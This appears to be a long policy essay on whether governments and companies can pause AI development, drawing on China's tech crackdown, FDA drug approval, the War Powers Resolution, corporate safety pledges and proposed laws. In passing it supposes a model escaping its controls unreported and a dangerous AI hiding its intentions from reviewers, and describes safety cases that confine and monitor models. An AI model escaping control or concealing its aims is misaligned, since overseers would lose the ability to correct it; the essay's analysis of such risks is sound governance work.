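China's action against its technology companies shows how quickly a government can stop profitable private businesses. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators ten days earlier. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed much of a large industry. The next month it limited under-18s to three hours of online games a week.

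An American president who wanted to do the same would face lawsuits and a divided Congress. China's leaders faced no comparable obstacle, and investors could not prevent large losses.

This was less clearly the work of one unchecked ruler. Weeks classes China after 1976 as a machine, but the country has since abolished its limit on presidential terms, and Xi Jinping has few obvious rivals. Either way, the Chinese system concentrates enough power to halt an industry within weeks.

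The government used that power mainly to control finance, large online platforms and children's time. It kept supporting AI and advanced chips. Its 2026 rules on human-like AI services are closer to the subject, but they regulate a particular use of AI, so a company could presumably follow them and still train a more capable model.

The governor of Texas paused grid approvals for data centres by executive order in August 2026. Texas has courts, competitive elections and a legislature, but the legislature's next regular session does not begin until January 2027, and the order avoided that wait. Like the local votes against data centres, the pause restrained AI only indirectly.

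The order resembles Nixon's more than China's campaign. An executive in a country with many checks can act quickly if he already controls something the activity needs, such as a budget or an approval. Finding out who controls what an activity needs may be a better way to predict who can stop it than classifying the whole regime.

### Power that a leader doesn't use

A leader who could stop AI development may want it to go faster. In the worked example, the sole ruler with an appetite for risk raised the risk further. Weeks argues that personalist systems select people who are more willing to use force. If that is right, and those people are also more willing to gamble on technology, the leaders with the most power to slow AI will often be the least interested in doing so.

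Such rulers may also want AI to protect their hold on power, which is the reason Way and Weeks gave for these rulers' interest in nuclear weapons. AI could watch citizens, or do work that once required loyal officials. A ruler who thinks his survival depends on AI will be slow to give it up, even if his scientists warn him about accidents.

The sole rulers in the example knew exactly how large the risk was, but a ruler who has filled his government with loyalists may be the last to hear that a model has escaped its controls, because his scientists may not tell him. Officials risk their careers by reporting the accident and may get away with keeping quiet. This is one of Stanley's obstacles to peace, and it is more dangerous in AI because the first warnings are likely to be technical and easy to explain away.

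Elected leaders can surround themselves with loyalists too. But if a president ignores an expert's warning, a senator can call the expert to a public hearing, and a newspaper can print what the expert says. This makes it harder for the president to remain ignorant by accident, though it doesn't force him to act, and it gives other people a chance to replace him with somebody who takes the warning more seriously.

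### Restraint that one person can lift

A leader who can stop something alone can usually restart it too. By 2023, Chinese officials were promising to support the private technology companies they had recently punished, and in February 2025 Xi met Jack Ma and other executives. A successor can reverse a decision just as easily. One Ming emperor halted China's great ocean voyages in 1424, and his son sent out another fleet a few years later.

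Suppose a leader who can lift a pause on AI alone has a one-in-five chance each year of deciding to do so. The pause then has about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If three people must agree to lift it, and each independently has the same one-in-five chance of wanting to, the chance that all three want to in a given year is 0.8 per cent, so the pause has about a 96 per cent chance of lasting five years.

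Real politicians don't change their minds independently of one another. News that a rival had secretly resumed training could persuade all three on the same day. The calculation therefore overstates how much protection the extra vetoes give, but they would still give some.

An American president deciding whether to match a Chinese pause would want to know whether it would last longer than his own. Even a sincere promise from a ruler with no checks may be worth little, because nothing holds him to it next year. He can also break it in secret more easily. The Soviet Union broke its promise on biological weapons for years, partly because no independent press or legislature could expose the programme.

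Countries with many checks also have trouble making lasting promises. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after a change of government. Vetoes make a statute harder to repeal, but a US president can reverse an executive order about as easily as China's leaders can reverse a decree.

### Are institutionalised governments safer with AI?

Strong checks probably make a government less likely to take a reckless new step, such as a secret crash programme to build superintelligence. Weeks found something similar about war. Her findings give much less reason to expect the same government to slow down companies that are already racing.

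A ruler without checks isn't a better bet either. He can stop faster, but he can also speed up faster, and the record on wars and emissions gives little sign that such rulers usually choose to stop. Someone who could choose a ruler they knew to be cautious and well informed might prefer him to a divided legislature, but citizens of a personalist regime don't get to choose their ruler.

Institutionalised governments therefore have a smaller advantage than the comforting forecast about the United States and China suggests. They are more likely to hear about a danger, can replace a leader committed to ignoring it, and can make restraint last once they have adopted it. But all three take time, and AI companies could train several new generations of models before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

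## Can the rules be changed so that going ahead needs a decision?

American law lets a company train an AI model unless somebody stops it. A legislature could reverse this with an *approval requirement*, a rule that forbids an activity until someone authorises it. If a company needed a licence for each large training run and the licensing office closed for a year, no such run would begin.

If going ahead needed approval, vetoes would protect restraint. In the earlier example, three people whose ideal levels of risk are 3, 5 and 7 must all agree. The risk is 6, and the next generation of models would raise it to 7.5. If the new models need approval, the first two people refuse and the risk stays at 6, whereas without that requirement policy drift raises it while they argue.

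The rule can also block models that most of them want. If the risk were 4 and the new models would raise it to 5.5, the people at 5 and 7 would want the models, but the person at 3 could refuse. Congress would also have to pass the requirement first, and the present veto players could prevent that.

### How drugs came to need permission

Congress has made this change before, for drugs. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug companies to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. But a company could still start selling without a decision from the FDA if the agency raised no objection within 60 days.

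In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which kept the 60-day review period from running out. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

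Kelsey had to keep acting to stop thalidomide from reaching the market. Under the law Congress passed in October 1962, the drug would have stayed off the market even if she had done nothing, because a company now has to show that its drug works and wait for the FDA to approve it before selling it.

The modern process still mixes the two kinds of default:

1. A company studies a new compound in the laboratory and in animals. It doesn't need the FDA's approval to do this research.
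2. It then asks to test the drug on people. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial can start, though an ethics board must also agree.
3. Trials usually move from a few dozen people, to check safety, to hundreds or thousands, to find out whether the drug works.
4. The company applies to sell the drug. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, but if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market.
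5. After approval, the drug stays on sale unless somebody removes it. A trial reported in 2019 found that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, didn't work. The manufacturer resisted, and the FDA needed until April 2023 to withdraw it.

An approval requirement therefore regulates one step and may leave others unregulated. The company that applied to sell thalidomide in the United States had already given samples to more than a thousand doctors, supposedly as an experiment, and some babies were harmed. An AI law that covered only sales would leave a similar gap, since a company could still use an unapproved model internally.

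### Which mistake a regulator fears

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a good one. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he couldn't find any case where a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. Hearings about drugs it should not have approved, he said, were too frequent to count.

Drug regulators are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because patients hurt by an approved drug can often identify the cause, while those who die during a review usually don't know that the drug would have saved them. Omission bias adds to this imbalance, since approval is an act and delay can look like doing nothing. The same fear of blame that makes a president wary of slowing AI would make a licensing official wary of letting it proceed.

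People do sometimes notice delay. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They were well organised and knew which drugs they were waiting for, and the agency made access easier. The FDA can also be too lenient. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones. They concluded that the agency's usual statistical standard was too strict for some deadly diseases, such as pancreatic cancer, but too lenient for some milder ones.

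People are unlikely to surround a government building because a slightly better chatbot has been delayed. But AI companies and their investors have more money than the activists did and might lobby just as hard.

### A clock that presidents learned to ignore

Congress tried to reverse the default for war in 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. He then has 60 days, plus up to 30 more if he needs them to withdraw safely. After that he must stop unless Congress has authorised the fighting or extended the deadline, so on paper the war ends if Congress does nothing.

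Presidents have found several ways round it. The clock depends on a report under one particular clause, so they usually send reports "consistent with" the resolution without citing that clause. Gerald Ford cited the clause in 1975, after the seizure of the American ship *Mayaguez*, but the fighting was already over.

In 1999 Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. His lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by paying for it, although under the resolution, funding counts as authorisation only if the funding law says so. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration argued that American operations in Libya were too limited to be "hostilities", and continued them past the deadline. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs.

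Members of Congress sued Clinton, but the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether he had broken the law. Congress can pass a resolution ordering a president to stop, but he can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 over the war in Yemen. Ending a war against a president's wishes can therefore still take a two-thirds vote in both houses, which is roughly the situation the 1973 law was supposed to change.

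The clock has had some influence. In 1983 it helped produce a compromise in which Congress authorised Ronald Reagan to keep marines in Lebanon for up to 18 months. Presidents may also have kept some operations short to avoid the argument.

The War Powers Resolution changed what is legal when Congress makes no decision, but it didn't change what happens in practice. The planes keep flying on the 61st day because the pilots take orders from the president, who also decides whether the 60-day clock has started. An unapproved drug is harder to sell because many people outside the company would have to cooperate, and pharmacists won't stock it and insurers won't pay for it.

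An AI licence would probably work better if outsiders had to help enforce it. A law could, for example, forbid data centres to host a large training run without a licence. Someone other than the company should also decide whether the rule applies. Otherwise, a company could describe a new model as a small update to the old one, much as Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities.

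### Promises that a company makes to itself

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic set danger levels in advance and promised to pause training if a model reached one before the company had the safeguards for that level. If that happened, doing nothing would mean restraint, because training could not continue until somebody built the safeguards.

But Anthropic tested its own models and could rewrite its own policy, which it did in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. So Anthropic now continues by default when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Experiments on broken commitments suggest that a president who made such a change might lose support, but Anthropic didn't need anyone's vote.

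The company has since also delayed its next model, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with the model's safety and security by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The pause ends with a review, which the company will conduct itself.

OpenAI's plan of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, comes closer to an approval requirement. The company wants structured safety documents to be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is safe to deploy, and OpenAI applies the idea earlier, during training. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because it can't yet make them as rigorous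 as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how a company should decide whether to go ahead with a training run. The training team writes the case for the run, explaining how it trained the model to behave and how it confines and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all training that relied on the case if a new problem later undermines it.

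If the trainers never write the case for continuing, the run doesn't continue. A single executive with doubts can also stop it with a veto. However, The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) filled part of this gap by describing a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

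OpenAI has also made restraint automatic in a few small matters. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a process in which work stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Nobody has to agree that the alert counts for the work to stop, whereas the War Powers clock depends on the president agreeing that it applies.

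Still, the people who can veto a run at OpenAI work for a company that profits from it, and the company can drop the procedure as Anthropic dropped its pledge.

### What the laws would do if nobody used them

Amodei's proposals for Congress would give some of these decisions to the government. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that officials could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the risk to society were unacceptable. If officials did nothing, the company would carry on.

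His waiting period works differently. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. If the agency did nothing, the company could go ahead when the time ran out. This is close to the drug law of 1938. An official worried about a model would have to find reasons for more time, as Kelsey did.

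He also wants safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. According to Common Dreams, companies would have to meet them before advancing their models further, while Mynavi News writes that authorities could stop a model that failed to meet them. The first version could make a company wait for approval, whereas the second lets it continue until an official finds a fault. Which of these applied would depend on the bill's wording. In October, AI safety advocates complained that a leaked bill from Anthropic would make it harder to stop a dangerous model, and the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

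OpenAI's Altman and Brockman propose that companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they don't explain who would enforce this. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that such scores are hard to compare between companies, so two companies could disagree about which of them needed permission.

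Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, fine the developer and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it stays on sale unless the Commission acts.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, are more like an approval requirement. A company has to complete an assessment before it can sell such a system, although in many cases it assesses itself. Most of these duties would have started in August 2026 if legislators had done nothing, but the EU passed a law postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. A majority voted for the delay even though the default favoured restraint.

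Illinois requires audits of AI developers. An audit can reveal that a company isn't following its own safety plan, and it may embarrass the company into changing course. But the audit requirement doesn't make the company get permission before its next training run. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi has a similar worry about compulsory risk reports, which he thinks a company could easily game.

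| Rule | What happens if nobody acts | Does it reverse the default? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge before February 2026 | Training pauses once the company finds that a model has outrun its safeguards | Yes, until the company rewrites the pledge |
| Anthropic's policy since then | Training continues if rivals are close | No, in a close race |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Reinforcement learning doesn't continue | Yes, but only inside the company |
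| Amodei's waiting period (proposed) | The new model can help build its successor after 60 to 90 days | Only for that time |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The model stays on sale | No, but the Commission can intervene |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, once they apply | The company can't sell the system until it finishes an assessment | Partly, since it often assesses itself |
| Illinois's audit law | Development continues | No; it adds reporting |

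None of the binding rules in the table makes a company get an official's permission before it trains a more capable model.

### Would a pause ever end?

If restraint is the default, a pause meant to be short could last for decades. Matthew Barnett made this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no fixed end date.

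Barnett describes three ways it could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power grew into a plan to close every reactor. Or they could set rules so strict that hardly anyone could meet them. Barnett believes American nuclear power has come close to this. New plants are legal, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

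A pause might also become harder to lift the longer it lasted. Chips and methods would keep improving, so when the pause ended, companies could suddenly train far more powerful models. Officials who foresaw this jump might prefer to extend the pause. People who fear for their jobs would also have reason to keep it.

Germany is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The country had already decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. In 2011, parliament voted to close them all by the end of 2022. The moratorium became permanent because a large majority wanted it to, not because nobody acted to lift it.

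Barnett also lists pauses that ended quickly. In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 2013, the FDA halted part of the market in home genetic tests, and in 2014, the US government paused funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous. Each pause ended with an explanation of what people had to do to proceed. The biologists agreed which precautions each kind of experiment needed, the FDA began to approve particular tests, and officials set up a review for proposals to study dangerous viruses. Three cases can't prove much, but they suggest that a pause is easier to end when it comes with conditions for resuming the work.

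A pause could also collapse. Barnett thinks any country could become enormously rich by breaking it, and the falling cost of computing would put powerful AI within more people's reach. If governments made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, and its price then halved every two to three years, it would return to its original price within about ten years. He concludes that only something like a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades. If he is right, an ordinary national licence is more likely to lose its effect than to last forever, unless people accept far more surveillance than they do now.

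### What a year's delay costs

Delay can kill people too. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that compares the deaths from waiting with the deaths from going too fast. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, then 0.75 per cent of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if a year of safety research reduces the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

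How fast the danger falls matters more than how large it is, so a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the danger from 20 per cent to 18, but not if it cuts it from 2 per cent to 1.9. Bostrom concludes that, for people alive today, a pause of a few years could be worthwhile but a decade or more probably wouldn't be.

Carlsmith also wants to count future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. For them, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, might destroy civilisation first. He assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of this each year, so a much smaller gain in safety would justify a delay. He thinks several years of delay would probably pass the test if everyone took part and the pause could end as soon as it stopped being useful, but neither condition is likely to hold completely.

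### Standards that nobody can meet, or that everybody can

An approval requirement needs a standard, and people who study AI safety disagree about whether a good one is possible. Barnett fears a standard that is too strict. He doubts that a company could prove its system safe within decades, because a dangerous AI might hide its intentions even under close examination.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, fears that requiring safety cases could instead lead reviewers to approve dangerous models. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to agree. He also thinks that checking a model before deployment may be too late, because thieves could steal a company's methods before it deploys anything.

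Both men start from the same gap in knowledge, and which of them is right may depend on who approves. A new government agency seems more exposed to Barnett's problem, because a public official who would take the blame for an accident is more likely to refuse for too long. OpenAI's system of vetoes seems more exposed to Westover's, because an executive whose rivals are gaining is more likely to accept a weak argument.

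The gap is partly scientific. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by deciding what belongs to the system and in what conditions it must be safe. For a lift, they can list the parts, the shaft and the maximum load. A general AI model might write software one day and negotiate with other AI systems the next, so it is much harder to say what a reviewer should test.

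### Saying how permission is earned

Carlsmith thinks people make restraint harder by imagining one long pause that ends when somebody solves the safety problem. He prefers rules that set out, at each new level of capability, what a company must do to reach the next one. He calls this "greenlighting". He also thinks a plan with a way forward is more likely to win support than one that only tells companies to stop.

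These rules shouldn't demand proof that a system is perfectly safe. If waiting has drawbacks, a regulator should weigh them against the benefits of another six months of research. The rules should also let researchers study AI systems during a pause, since that research is the main reason for having one. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does this on a small scale. Mynavi News reports that a new model can still help with safety and security work during that period if it is safe enough to use internally.

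Deadlines can keep a cautious official from delaying a decision forever. The FDA has had target dates for its drug decisions since 1992, and drug companies pay fees that help it meet them. Missing a date embarrasses the agency, but the drug still can't be sold until the agency approves it. An AI regulator could work to a similar deadline and give written reasons for each refusal, so that a company would know what to fix.

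The standards may also have to change if some developers ignore them. Carlsmith notes that when unapproved projects are catching up, it could make sense to let approved ones move sooner. But that gives every licensed company a reason to exaggerate how close its rivals are, so the regulator would need its own evidence of what those rivals can do.
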